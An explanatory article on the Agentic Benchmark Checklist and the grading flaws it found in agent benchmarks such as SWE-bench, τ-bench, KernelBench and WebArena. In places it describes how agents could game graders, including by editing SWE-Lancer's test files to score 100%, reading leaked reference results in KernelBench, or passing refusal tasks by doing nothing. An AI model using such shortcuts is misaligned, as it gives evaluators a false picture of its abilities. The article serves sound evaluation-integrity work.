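# The Agentic Benchmark Checklist and rigorous evaluation of AI agents

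## What agent benchmarks measure and how the checklist was made

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) is a list of 43 checks for tests that score AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a model takes several steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to complete a task. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the list in July 2025 and was presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS at the end of that year. AI companies publish scores from such tests when they release a model, and researchers and customers rely on them to decide what to work on or buy. Zhu, Jin and colleagues had found that many of the scores were wrong because a test passed agents that had not completed the task or failed agents that had.

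### How an agentic benchmark works

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks, with an environment and a grading method, for scoring AI agents. Each task starts with an instruction in ordinary language. The example in Yuxuan Zhu's slides for the NeurIPS talk is to book a flight from San Francisco to Detroit on 22 August 2025 for at most $350. The agent acts in a simulated environment, here a copy of an airline's booking system, and has tools to search for flights, read a customer's record or make a reservation. The model reads the instruction, picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action, until it stops or runs out of turns. The harness is the software that runs the agent on the tasks and collects its results.

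The grader then checks whether the agent completed the task by comparing the result with the ground truth, meaning the answer, final state or test suite that the benchmark's builders treat as correct. The agent's own account of its work may have little effect on the grade. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent's closing message ("Your flight has been booked") from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

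An agent's score on a benchmark is usually the share of tasks it passes. Because models behave differently from run to run, careful testers give each task several attempts. Two common measures combine the results: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%. The score also depends on the software that turns the model into an agent, so the same model can score differently in another agent.

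Agent benchmarks are harder to grade than multiple-choice tests, which have one correct letter per question. Blind guessing among four options earns 25% on average, and readers can allow for that when they interpret a score. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post on the newsletter of Daniel Kang, the paper's senior author, describes two difficulties with agents. First, simulators are fragile, so a bug in a copied website can make a task impossible or let an agent take a shortcut. Second, agent tasks have no simple answer key. Working code can take countless forms, so benchmark builders have to write tests for it or ask another model to judge it, and both methods can go wrong.

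*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks automatically before release, treats each task's instructions, environment and grading scripts as one system, in which a small mismatch can spoil the measurement even when every part looks reasonable alone. Task order can also affect scores. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found that WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of real websites, limits how often a user may post on its copy of Reddit, so an agent that takes the posting tasks one after another fails more of them, whatever its skill. They also noted that, at a limit of $4 per task, one run of a coding agent through the more than 2,000 tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench could cost over $8,000, which may be why so few published agent scores come with error bars.

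### Two links between ability and score

Readers want a benchmark score to tell them whether an agent has a capability, but the score records only what the grader reported. Zhu and his co-authors separate the connection between capability and score into two links. The first is between the agent having the capability (C) and the agent completing the task (S), and the second is between S and the grader reporting success (G).

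- **Task validity:** C ⟺ S. An agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** S ⟺ G. The grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

If both hold, then C ⟺ G, and a pass is evidence of the capability. Each "if and only if" contains two claims, one for each direction, so a task can go wrong in four ways.

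In a hypothetical task, a clinic wants its agent to move Mrs Okafor's appointment to the earliest free slot after 3 p.m. on Thursday and email her the new time. The task is meant to test whether the agent can handle a calendar under constraints. If the calendar program has a "next available" button, and the next available slot happens to be the right one, an agent without that capability can complete the task by pressing the button without reading the constraint and then sending the standard email. This is a false pass. If the test's mail server is down, no agent can finish, however able, and every fail is a false fail. Both errors are caused by faults in the task.

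Separately, the grader can give the wrong result. Suppose it checks only that Mrs Okafor has an appointment on Thursday at 3:20. An agent that adds the new appointment but leaves the old one in place and sends no email will pass, though it has not done what the clinic wanted. Or suppose two doctors are free at 3:20 and the ground truth lists only one of them. An agent that picks the other has done the job, but the grader will fail it.

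None of this is visible in the score, so somebody has to read the records of individual runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, sorting them into real agent failures, correct work that the grader had rejected, broken tasks, and cases with too little evidence to tell. Two AI judges and two groups of people labelled the runs, and the people saw neither the judges' labels nor each other's. Because the sample contains only recorded failures, the method can find false fails but not false passes.

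False fails can lower a score substantially. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found faults in both the grader, which rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", and the tasks, some of which had ambiguous instructions or involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive agent harness, the model scored 95%. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the repairs and how much from the new harness.

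The two conditions are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers, includes a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu's slides use this as the example of a task validity failure, in which an agent can succeed without the capability being tested. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), which applies the theory of psychological testing to agent benchmarks, also treats it as a task validity problem. Yet the assessment on the project's website gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and deducts points on the grading checks. The right classification depends on what counts as completing the task. An idle agent has completed it without any skill if the task is to leave the database in the correct state. If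 the task is to look up the ticket and turn the customer down, the agent has not completed it and the grader made a mistake. The pass is false under either reading, but a benchmark's marks on each half of the checklist depend partly on how assessors define the task.

No real test could meet the two conditions literally, since capable agents sometimes make mistakes and incapable ones sometimes get lucky, so the conditions work better as a target. They also cover only part of what measurement specialists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to. Caban includes in construct validity whether the tasks cover the full range of the ability and whether the scores predict performance in real use. A benchmark could satisfy both of ABC's conditions on every task and still consist only of easy appointments at one clinic. ABC addresses that gap through its reporting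 rules, one of which is that builders should explain how what they measure relates to the capability they care about.

### How the authors built the list

The authors collected the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon used in release posts, technical reports and papers for models released between January 2024 and March 2025. They added benchmarks that had won awards at peer-reviewed venues, for a total of 78. They then kept only the agentic ones, which they defined as tests that require multistep reasoning or running commands. This excluded fact questions and short programming exercises.

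The number of benchmarks left is not entirely clear. The authors write in their appendix that they collected 25 agentic benchmarks, but their table has 17 rows, and they use 17 when they discuss the study's limits. Kang's post also gives 17, so that is the safer number. Part of the gap may come from mathematics sets such as MATH-500 and HiddenMath, which the authors marked as agentic in their list of 78 but left out of the shorter table. Eight of the 17 test software engineering, which reflects what companies chose to advertise in those fifteen months.

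The authors picked ten of the 17 benchmarks to examine in depth. They wanted benchmarks with open code that together covered every type of capability and every method of grading, but the sample includes no mathematics because the only mathematics benchmark among the 17, FrontierMath, is not open.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | What the grader looks at |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software projects | The projects' unit tests |
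| SWE-Lancer | Do freelance programming jobs | Tests that imitate a user's whole workflow |
| KernelBench | Write fast code for graphics processors | Results on random inputs |
| BIRD | Turn a question into a database query | The data that the query returns |
| Cybench | Solve cybersecurity challenges | A match with the known answer |
| MLE-bench | Enter past machine-learning competitions | Position on the competition's leaderboard |
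| GAIA | Answer questions a general assistant might get | A match with the known answer |
| τ-bench | Serve simulated customers under company rules | The final database, and sometimes required words in the reply |
| WebArena | Carry out errands on copied websites | Text matches, an AI judge, and the state of the site |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | The state of files, programs and web pages |

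The checks have four sources. The first is the authors' experience. Zhu had led the work on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications, and his co-author Andy Zhang had led Cybench. Zhu and Kang had also helped to write UTBoost, a study that added tests to SWE-bench and found faulty code that had passed. The second and third sources are good practice in existing benchmarks and failures that the authors or others had found. The rule that an agent must have no access to the answers draws on good practice in Cybench, which kept agents and answers apart, and on the failure of SWE-Lancer to do so. Finally, for established techniques that benchmarks borrow, the authors turned to the fields with the most expertise in them. Their check against tests that pass or fail at random, for instance, is based on a survey of "flaky tests" in software engineering.

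An appendix table traces the checks to these sources but has only 41 rows. The printable version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has all 43 checks: 10 on tasks, 20 on outcomes and 13 on reporting. The outcome checks are sorted by grading method, so a benchmark that uses no AI judge skips the checks on AI judges. The reporting checks cover flaws that builders cannot remove and should therefore disclose. Most checks are included because someone had encountered the fault or the remedy in practice. The authors tried the list on CVE-Bench but did not run experiments to find which checks improve accuracy most.

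The conference version of the paper has 26 authors, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Stanford, Berkeley, Yale, Princeton, MIT, the research organisation Transluce, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, Amazon, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Four of the authors worked at the institute. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded part of the research.

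Two of the 26, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had also written *AI Agents That Matter*, the 2024 paper with the Reddit copy example. Kapoor and colleagues chose 17 agent benchmarks to examine and found that only five had, or planned, a suitable set of held-back tasks. Without such a set, developers can fit an agent to the tasks they have seen. Their main example was STeP, then the top agent on WebArena with a score of 35.8%. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks, such as adding a particular ending to a web address to reach a user's profile, which works only until the website changes its addresses. In ABC's terms, success through such procedures is a failure of task validity, because the agent doesn't need a general ability to use the web. ABC keeps the earlier paper's concerns about shortcuts and about services that become unavailable during a test, but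 leaves out its first recommendation, to report what an agent costs to run alongside its accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues admit several limits. They studied only benchmarks that the top companies used during a fifteen-month window, so the checklist may miss problems that occur elsewhere. Their findings apply to each benchmark as it stood when they wrote, and later versions may be better or worse. They also based their categories on what agents could do at the time, and expected that more capable agents might bring grading problems the checklist does not cover. Anthropic has since described a possible example from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the benchmark's builders had planned for, and the grader scored the attempt as a failure. One of ABC's checks requires the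 ground truth to include every successful end state, but builders can list only the ones they have thought of.

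## Checks on tasks and grading, and the flaws they found

### Checks on the tasks

Three of the ten task checks are about tools. Builders should specify the version of every tool, because code written for one version of a programming library may crash in another. Zhu and colleagues noted that MLE-bench's instructions leave out the versions of Python and of the machine-learning library PyTorch. Any online service that the agent needs must stay available during the run. It must also not cut the agent off with a rate limit, which happened with WebArena's copy of Reddit. If a service goes down, the harness should detect this and either stop the evaluation or handle the error, so that the outage isn't counted as the agent's failure.

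Three more checks cover the environment. One requires the harness to clear all leftover data between runs, so that one attempt cannot affect the next. BIRD does not reset its database. Another requires that the agent have no access to the ground truth. On SWE-Lancer, agents could alter the benchmark's test files and score 100% without completing any of the programming jobs. KernelBench ran the reference program and then the agent's program in the same process, so the correct results could still be in the graphics processor's memory when the agent's code started. Agents could have cheated on both benchmarks, but Zhu and colleagues do not estimate how often this happened.

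The last environment check is that the setup must not change after release, which rules out live websites. OSWorld has 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, and many of its grading scripts look for a named element in a web page's code. Kang's post shows that when one such element, "search-date", disappeared from a site, the grader began to mark correct actions as wrong. Similar changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks by the time Zhu and colleagues examined them. They calculated that this lowered the browser score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. Since 13 out of 46 is also 28%, the figure implies that UI-TARS would have passed all the broken tasks, so a weaker agent would have lost less. The project's website advises builders to use frozen copies of websites where they can.

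The remaining four checks are about implementation. Someone should verify that the ground truth is correct and that each task can be solved. An oracle solver, a reference solution that runs automatically, does part of this checking. SWE-bench already has one, because each of its tasks is a real software problem that a programmer has fixed. OSWorld has none, though running one regularly would probably have revealed the broken browser tasks. An oracle solver shows that the grader accepts a correct solution, but not that it rejects wrong ones. To test that, builders need to run trivial agents or deliberately faulty solutions.

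The tenth check has two versions. UIUC Kang Lab's printable list requires that the implementation contain no vulnerability that lets an agent pass without completing the task, which nobody can prove for a complicated benchmark. The paper's more practical version is to run some agents before release and investigate odd results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

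Zhu and colleagues cite τ-bench as a good example of this practice. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) ran each of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task with a low or zero success rate. This is a good way to find impossible tasks, but it does not find tasks that are too easy to pass, which turned out to be τ-bench's main problem.

### Checks on the grading

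Each grading method has its own checks, and some benchmarks combine several methods.

| Grading method | What builders should do |
|---|---|
| Matching all or part of a reply | Accept other wordings of the correct answer; allow for extra words |
| Matching part of a reply | Handle negations such as "not"; prevent agents from passing by listing every possible answer; choose answers that are hard to guess |
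| AI judge | Give evidence of the judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people; protect it from manipulation |
| Unit or end-to-end tests | Verify the tests, for example by hand; measure their quality with objective metrics |
| End-to-end tests | Exercise all relevant parts of the code; prevent tests from passing or failing at random |
| Fuzz tests | Include edge cases; cover every relevant kind of input; use inputs that affect the output |
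| State matching | Include every state that a successful agent could reach; check irrelevant parts of the state too; choose end states that a trivial change cannot produce |
| Matching a final answer after reasoning | State the required format; make lucky guesses unlikely |
| Quality metric | Choose a metric that agents cannot raise without doing the work |

The simplest graders compare the agent's reply with a stored answer. If they require an exact match, "63 min" fails when the stored answer is "63 minutes". Builders therefore have to allow for different wordings, unless the instructions set a format and the agent ignores it. Graders that look for the stored answer anywhere in the reply accept more wordings but are easier to fool. "This ticket is not refundable" passes when the stored answer is "refundable". An agent can also pass by copying out everything it finds, because the right answer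 will be somewhere in the text. WebArena's grader had this weakness because it ignored irrelevant material in the reply.

Benchmarks for long reasoning usually extract a final answer from the agent's output, and the extraction can fail. Graders for the mathematics dataset MATH look for the answer after the word "Answer:". Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which Hynek Kydlíček and Greg Gandenberger found that unstated assumptions about format lowered scores by 5.3%. Other tasks, such as building the most accurate prediction model, have no correct answer to compare with. MLE-bench ranks the agent's entry on the leaderboard of a past competition, and Zhu and colleagues judged that metric hard to exploit.

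WebArena also uses a model to judge some replies. One task is to find the total time to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the judge marked it correct. On tasks where the correct answer was "N/A", the judge accepted an empty reply, so a trivial agent could pass them.

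Zhu and colleagues report that WebArena's faulty string matching and judging overstate agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Kang's post gives the lower figure as 1.6. A memorable mistake like the one about the airport doesn't show how often a judge is wrong, so builders need to compare the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of replies. They should also run the judge repeatedly on the same replies to check whether its verdicts are consistent.

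### Tests of code

SWE-bench grades an agent's patch (its changes to the code) with unit tests, which check individual functions. Some of these tests failed before the original programmer fixed the problem and should pass with the agent's patch, while others already passed and should still pass. The tests come from the software projects, whose programmers did not write them to catch every wrong solution an AI might produce.

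One task comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its function PolyFit fits a curve to pairs of values, x and y, and the task was to make it handle missing data. The agent IBM SWE-1.0 wrote a patch that dropped the missing values from each list separately, then stopped with an error if the lists had different lengths. The project's test removed x and y from the same rows, so the lists had equal lengths and the patch passed. PolyFit crashes if only an x is missing, so the patch didn't fix the problem.

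*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found such gaps by having GPT-4o write additional tests. The software first looked for places in a project's code where a test might be missing. It then ran the new tests on the original programmer's fix and on the agent's patch. Where the results differed, two of the authors read the code to decide whether the original tests had been inadequate.

They found inadequate tests in 36 SWE-bench tasks. Of these, 26 are among the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that 93 professional developers had vetted for OpenAI, and 23 are among the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset that shares some tasks with Verified. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the tests for the 26 Verified tasks, but 92 of those patches were wrong.

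The harness also misread the log of test results when, for instance, a test's name and its result were on different lines. These misreadings caused errors in the lists of required tests for over half the tasks in each subset. After correcting both problems, Yu, Zhu and colleagues counted 169 wrong patches that had passed on Verified and 176 on Lite.

This changed the ranks of 18 of 44 agents on Lite (40.9%) and 11 of 45 on Verified (24.4%), according to the tables by Yu, Zhu and colleagues, which use the leaderboards of 15 December 2024. Kang's post gives the same percentages, rounded, but the appendix to the ABC paper has them the wrong way round. The appendix's figures for how much agents' scores were overestimated, 2.3% for Verified and 1.6% for Lite, also seem to be swapped. No agent in the Verified table lost more than 1.6 percentage points, and the largest loss on Lite was 2.7.

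These small losses changed so many ranks because the agents' scores were very close. Amazon's Q Developer Agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent then lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%.

UTBoost probably missed many gaps because it could examine only tasks that at least one agent had passed, and it used a single model to write the tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) went further by writing tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran, then generating plausible but wrong patches and writing tests to catch those. The new tests made grading stricter for 251 of the 500 Verified tasks and rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

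Stricter tests may reject a correct patch that works differently from the original fix, so Yu, Cao and colleagues added a step to prevent this. They also classified 100 of the rejected patches and found that 46% had faulty logic, 29% fixed only part of the problem, and the rest mishandled data types or boundary cases.

In ABC, Zhu and colleagues suggest measuring test quality with metrics such as coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. In the 2026 experiment, targeting uncovered code raised the number of tasks with stronger tests only from 190 to 198. Adding the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. High coverage is useful, but a test can run a line of code without detecting that it gives the wrong result.

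A project may reject even a correct patch. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they would have rejected many of them. Their standard was stricter than the one SWE-bench was built to apply. The benchmark's tasks also have faults besides missing tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are invalid.

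End-to-end tests imitate a user's whole workflow, so they should cover each path a user might take through the software. Their results are also more likely to vary between runs. SWE-Lancer's tests have fixed time limits, so a correct program could fail on a slow machine.

KernelBench uses fuzz testing to check the kernels that agents write, which are small programs for a graphics processor. It runs each kernel and a reference program on random inputs and compares the outputs. The inputs are tensors, which are arrays of numbers. KernelBench varied the numbers but not the tensors' shape or memory layout, so a kernel could pass even if it would fail on a tensor with another shape or layout.

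To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues sampled three AI-written kernels for each of KernelBench's level 1 tasks. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws in these kernels and write tests to expose them, then checked the tests by hand. They ran the tests on all the kernels from an earlier project by Robert Lange and colleagues, and concluded that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. The figure describes only one system's output. It also depends on what a kernel is for. A kernel that works only on the shape in the task is a poor general replacement, but it may be all that a particular program needs.

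Some of KernelBench's tests could not catch a kernel that skipped the calculation. One task involves relu(x − 2), where relu turns negative numbers into zero. If every random x is between 0 and 1, the answer is always zero, and a kernel that only returns zeros will pass. Another involves mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns a list of numbers into fractions that add up to 1, so their mean depends only on how many there are. Including inputs above 2 would fix the relu task, but the softmax task needs a different function.

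### Matching states, and the case of τ-bench

When an agent's job is to change something, such as a booking or a file, the grader can compare the final state of the environment with a stored one. Builders should list every successful end state and also check parts of the environment unrelated to the task. OSWorld and WebArena check only the relevant parts, so an agent could do the job, delete an unrelated file and still pass. Builders should also make the correct state hard to reach by accident.

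τ-bench does well on the first two points. Yao and colleagues wrote the simulated customers' instructions so that only one final database would be correct, and the grader compares the whole database. It calculates the grade, r, as

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the stored one and 0 if it does not. The second term, r_output, is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the required text. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To pass, an agent has to register the return of the bottle, make no other change to the database, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent is very unlikely to do all that by luck.

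The formula works badly for tasks that should end in a refusal, like the non-refundable ticket. An idle agent gets an r_action of 1 on these tasks, and also an r_output of 1 if no text is required. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that ended every conversation immediately, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (7 of 115). In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed about 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than the idle agent, and 61% of the retail tasks.

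A second trivial agent output all the data in the database. It scored 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail. It passed some tasks because they require only a piece of text that the database contains, or something as short as "4", but most of its passes came from the same loophole as before. Copying out the data added only one airline task and four retail tasks, so the paper's two overestimates for τ-bench, 38% and 40%, largely overlap.

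Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure reliability. It counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on all k attempts. GPT-4o's retail score fell from 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight, but the trivial agents' scores stay the same for any k because these agents behave the same way every time.

The 38% is the score an agent with no skill can get, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as an overestimate of performance. GPT-4o scored only 35% on the airline tasks, so its score cannot have been 38 points too high. The model may well have handled some of the refusal tasks correctly, by looking up the ticket, reading the policy and turning the customer down. Somebody would have to read its conversations to find out how many of its passes came from handling the task correctly.

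Yao and colleagues knew that their grader could pass an agent that had broken the rules. They wrote that a grade of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for success, and gave the example of an agent that registers a return without asking the customer to confirm it. They did not report a score for a do-nothing agent, which would have shown how large the gap between passing and succeeding was. ABC includes reporting such a score among its checks.

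## Reporting rules and the scores of ten benchmarks

### What builders should report

ABC includes 13 checks on what benchmark builders report or provide, such as the score of a do-nothing agent. UIUC Kang Lab's printable list sorts these checks into three groups. The last column below shows how many of the ten benchmarks met each check, according to the assessments Zhu and colleagues published in their appendix.

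| Group | What builders should do | Benchmarks that did |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and purpose | Release at least part of the benchmark | 10 |
| | Release the harness | 9 |
| | Guard against contamination, for example with a private test set | 3 |
| | Update the tasks over time, or plan to | 1 |
| | Explain how the results relate to the capability of interest | 10 |
| | Say whether the benchmark evaluates a model or a whole agent | 10 |
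| Known flaws | Describe steps to prevent, find and correct flaws | 8 |
| | Discuss the possible effects of unavoidable flaws | 6 |
| | Estimate those effects in numbers | 3 |
| Interpretation | Report statistical significance, such as confidence intervals | 1 |
| | Advise readers on interpreting scores in light of the flaws | 2 |
| | Report a non-AI baseline, such as human experts | 6 |
| | Report the score of a trivial agent | 1 |

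Contamination means a model saw the tasks or answers during training. A private test set makes this less likely, and new tasks help once the old ones have spread.

Builders should say whether they are evaluating a model or a whole agent because the software around a model can matter more than the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an audit of 254 submissions to SWE-bench, found that scores for the same model differed by up to 29.8 percentage points from one agent to another. The scores of the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified spanned only 8.8 points. The audit compared existing submissions, so some of the 29.8 points may have causes other than the agent software.

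The two baselines help readers interpret an agent's score. A human expert's score suggests how much of the benchmark is achievable, and a trivial agent's score shows how much an agent can get without any skill. Only GAIA reported a score for something like a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

Zhu and colleagues write that 80% of the benchmarks fail to acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation, and Zhu repeats the figure in his slides. Their own assessments are milder, with eight of the ten benchmarks earning the point for describing steps taken against flaws and six earning the point for discussing the flaws' effects. The 80% figure matches the result of the check on advice to readers, which eight benchmarks failed.

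ABC omits cost and covers few details of how the builders ran their own agents. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers on whether a reader could work out which benchmark version, agent software and model settings the researchers had used, what the runs cost, and why agents failed. Each item earned 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38, and four papers on older tests with fixed questions averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models or identified the exact software image in which the agents worked.

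MLE-bench met 12 of ABC's 13 reporting checks but scored 0.30 in this audit. Much of the difference comes from what the two assessments check, because a paper can disclose its flaws and still omit the settings. Some of it may come from the sources used, since Moghadasi and Ghaderi had to score MLE-bench from its abstract and code repository after a web version of the paper failed to load.

The gap between 0.38 and 0.66 is only a rough guide, because one person scored all twelve papers in a single pass. The marks for cost also look uneven. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero although its paper gives the training time of the builders' own model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that they measured disclosure, and that a low-scoring paper may still describe careful work.

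### The BIRD example

To show what good reporting looks like, Zhu and colleagues wrote a model report for BIRD, the database-query benchmark. BIRD's grader runs the agent's query and a reference query and compares the results, so a wrong reference can produce a wrong grade. Using an audit by a team at Arcwise, they put the share of wrong reference queries at 11.65%. The preprint of their paper then estimates an agent's true success rate, μ, from its observed rate, p₀, and the share of wrong references, e:

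μ = e + (1 − 2e)p₀

The leading agent, CHASE-SQL with Google's Gemini, had an observed rate of 74.9%. The formula gives 0.1165 + 0.767 × 0.749, or 69.1%. The 95% confidence interval is

μ ± 1.96 × √(μ(1 − μ)/N)

where N is the number of questions. With the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, the interval runs from 66.8% to 71.4%. It overlaps with the intervals of the next twelve agents, so the model report gives CHASE-SQL a possible rank of 1 to 13. It advises readers to use the intervals when they choose a model, rather than the success rate alone.

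That advice is sensible, but the formula gives the wrong result for an agent that does nothing. The model report also lists such an agent's score on BIRD as 0%. With p₀ = 0, the formula estimates the agent's true success rate at 11.65% instead of 0%.

The formula wrongly assumes that a fail is as likely to be mistaken as a pass. Its first term, (1 − e)p₀, is the share of tasks that the agent rightly passed, and its second, e(1 − p₀), is the share that it failed but should have passed. But for an agent that does nothing, every fail is correct. The same assumption moves every score towards 50%, lowering the scores of good agents and raising those of bad ones. T5-Base, last on the leaderboard with 6.3%, gets an interval of 14.6% to 18.4%.

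Other assumptions give quite different results. Suppose that the grader gives the wrong verdict on a share e of the tasks, whether or not the agent's answer is right. An agent with a true success rate p would then have an observed rate of e + (1 − 2e)p. This is the paper's formula with the true and observed rates swapped. Solving it for p gives

p = (p₀ − e)/(1 − 2e) = (0.749 − 0.1165)/0.767 ≈ 82.5%

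This assumption doesn't fit the do-nothing agent either, because that agent would pass 11.65% of the tasks by luck and in fact passes none. A wrong query rarely returns the same data as a different wrong query. So suppose instead that a wrong reference fails every answer, that a correct reference always leads to the right verdict, and that the agent is equally good on both kinds of task. The observed rate is then (1 − e)p, and

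p = p₀/(1 − e) = 0.749/0.8835 ≈ 84.8%

The do-nothing agent now gets 0%, as it should. Neither of these calculations is in the paper. Both give CHASE-SQL a true rate above its observed 74.9%, whereas the paper's formula gives a lower one.

The formula also shrinks the gaps between agents by 23%, which makes their ranks look less certain than they are. If the intervals are drawn around the observed scores instead, CHASE-SQL could rank anywhere from 1st to 7th.

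Later work from the same laboratory suggests that wrong references usually lower scores. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 agents on both versions. Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected version. On average, 16.4 fails became passes and 8.0 passes became fails. The agent CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first.

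The 8.0 lost passes show that a wrong reference can reward a wrong answer. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had twice made the same mistake as BIRD's annotators, who forgot to exclude duplicates from a count. Jin and colleagues also reworded 19 of the questions, so some agents may have done better because the questions were clearer.

The size of e is also uncertain. Jin and colleagues counted 161 faulty examples (32.3%) in Arcwise's audit of 498. Zhu and colleagues took a figure of 11.65% from the same audit, which corresponds to 58 examples. They don't explain the figure, but they may have counted only some kinds of error. With an AI agent's help, Jin and colleagues then found errors, including ambiguous questions, in 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%). At that rate 1 − 2e is negative, and the paper's formula would rank the agents in reverse order.

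All three formulas assume that a wrong reference always produces a wrong verdict, or at least a fail. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 questions in the sample of 100, but only about 24 verdicts changed for the average agent. Builders can better measure how much their errors matter by correcting a random sample of tasks and grading the agents again, as Jin and colleagues did.

### Leaders too close to rank

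SWE-bench Verified met only four of the 13 reporting checks. It lacked confidence intervals, which would have shown that its leaderboard can't separate the best agents. In September 2026, *Coding Agents Have Converged* compared each of the top 30 entries with the next one down and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. The top ten all passed the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so their results differed on only 164 of the 500 tasks.

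The usual confidence interval accounts only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes, not for grading errors. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, measured both for the top thirty agents on SWE-bench Verified, re-checking their patches with the stricter tests from the SWE-ABS study. Those tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches.

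The share that the tests rejected ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. If it had been equal for every agent, the ranking would have changed little. After allowing for chance, Dong and colleagues estimated that the share typically varied between agents by about 2 percentage points, while neighbours on the leaderboard were usually only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

Eighteen neighbouring pairs of agents had different scores, and the stricter tests reversed the order of eight of them. Dong and colleagues found that deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight pairs, so the reversals don't show that the original tests had ranked these agents wrongly. The order of neighbouring agents was mostly noise, and the stricter tests didn't make it reliable.

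The stricter tests did help to identify the leading group, reducing the number of agents statistically tied with the leader from 23 of the thirty to five. Dong and colleagues suggest that leaderboards report tiers of tied agents instead of individual ranks. Their analysis assumes that the SWE-ABS tests are correct. They could only simulate the effect of tests rejecting correct patches, because nobody has released data on these rejections for each agent.

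### How the ten benchmarks scored

Zhu and colleagues scored each benchmark on each part of the checklist as the percentage of applicable checks it met. The project's website also gives an overall score, which is the average of the scores for the three parts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Outcomes | Reporting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 90 | 100 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 |
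| GAIA | 60 | 100 | 53.8 | 71.3 |
| τ-bench | 100 | 50 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| OSWorld | 80 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| SWE-Lancer | 80 | 50 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 50 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| BIRD | 60 | 50 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| WebArena | 40 | 50 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| KernelBench | 80 | 0 | 53.8 | 44.6 |

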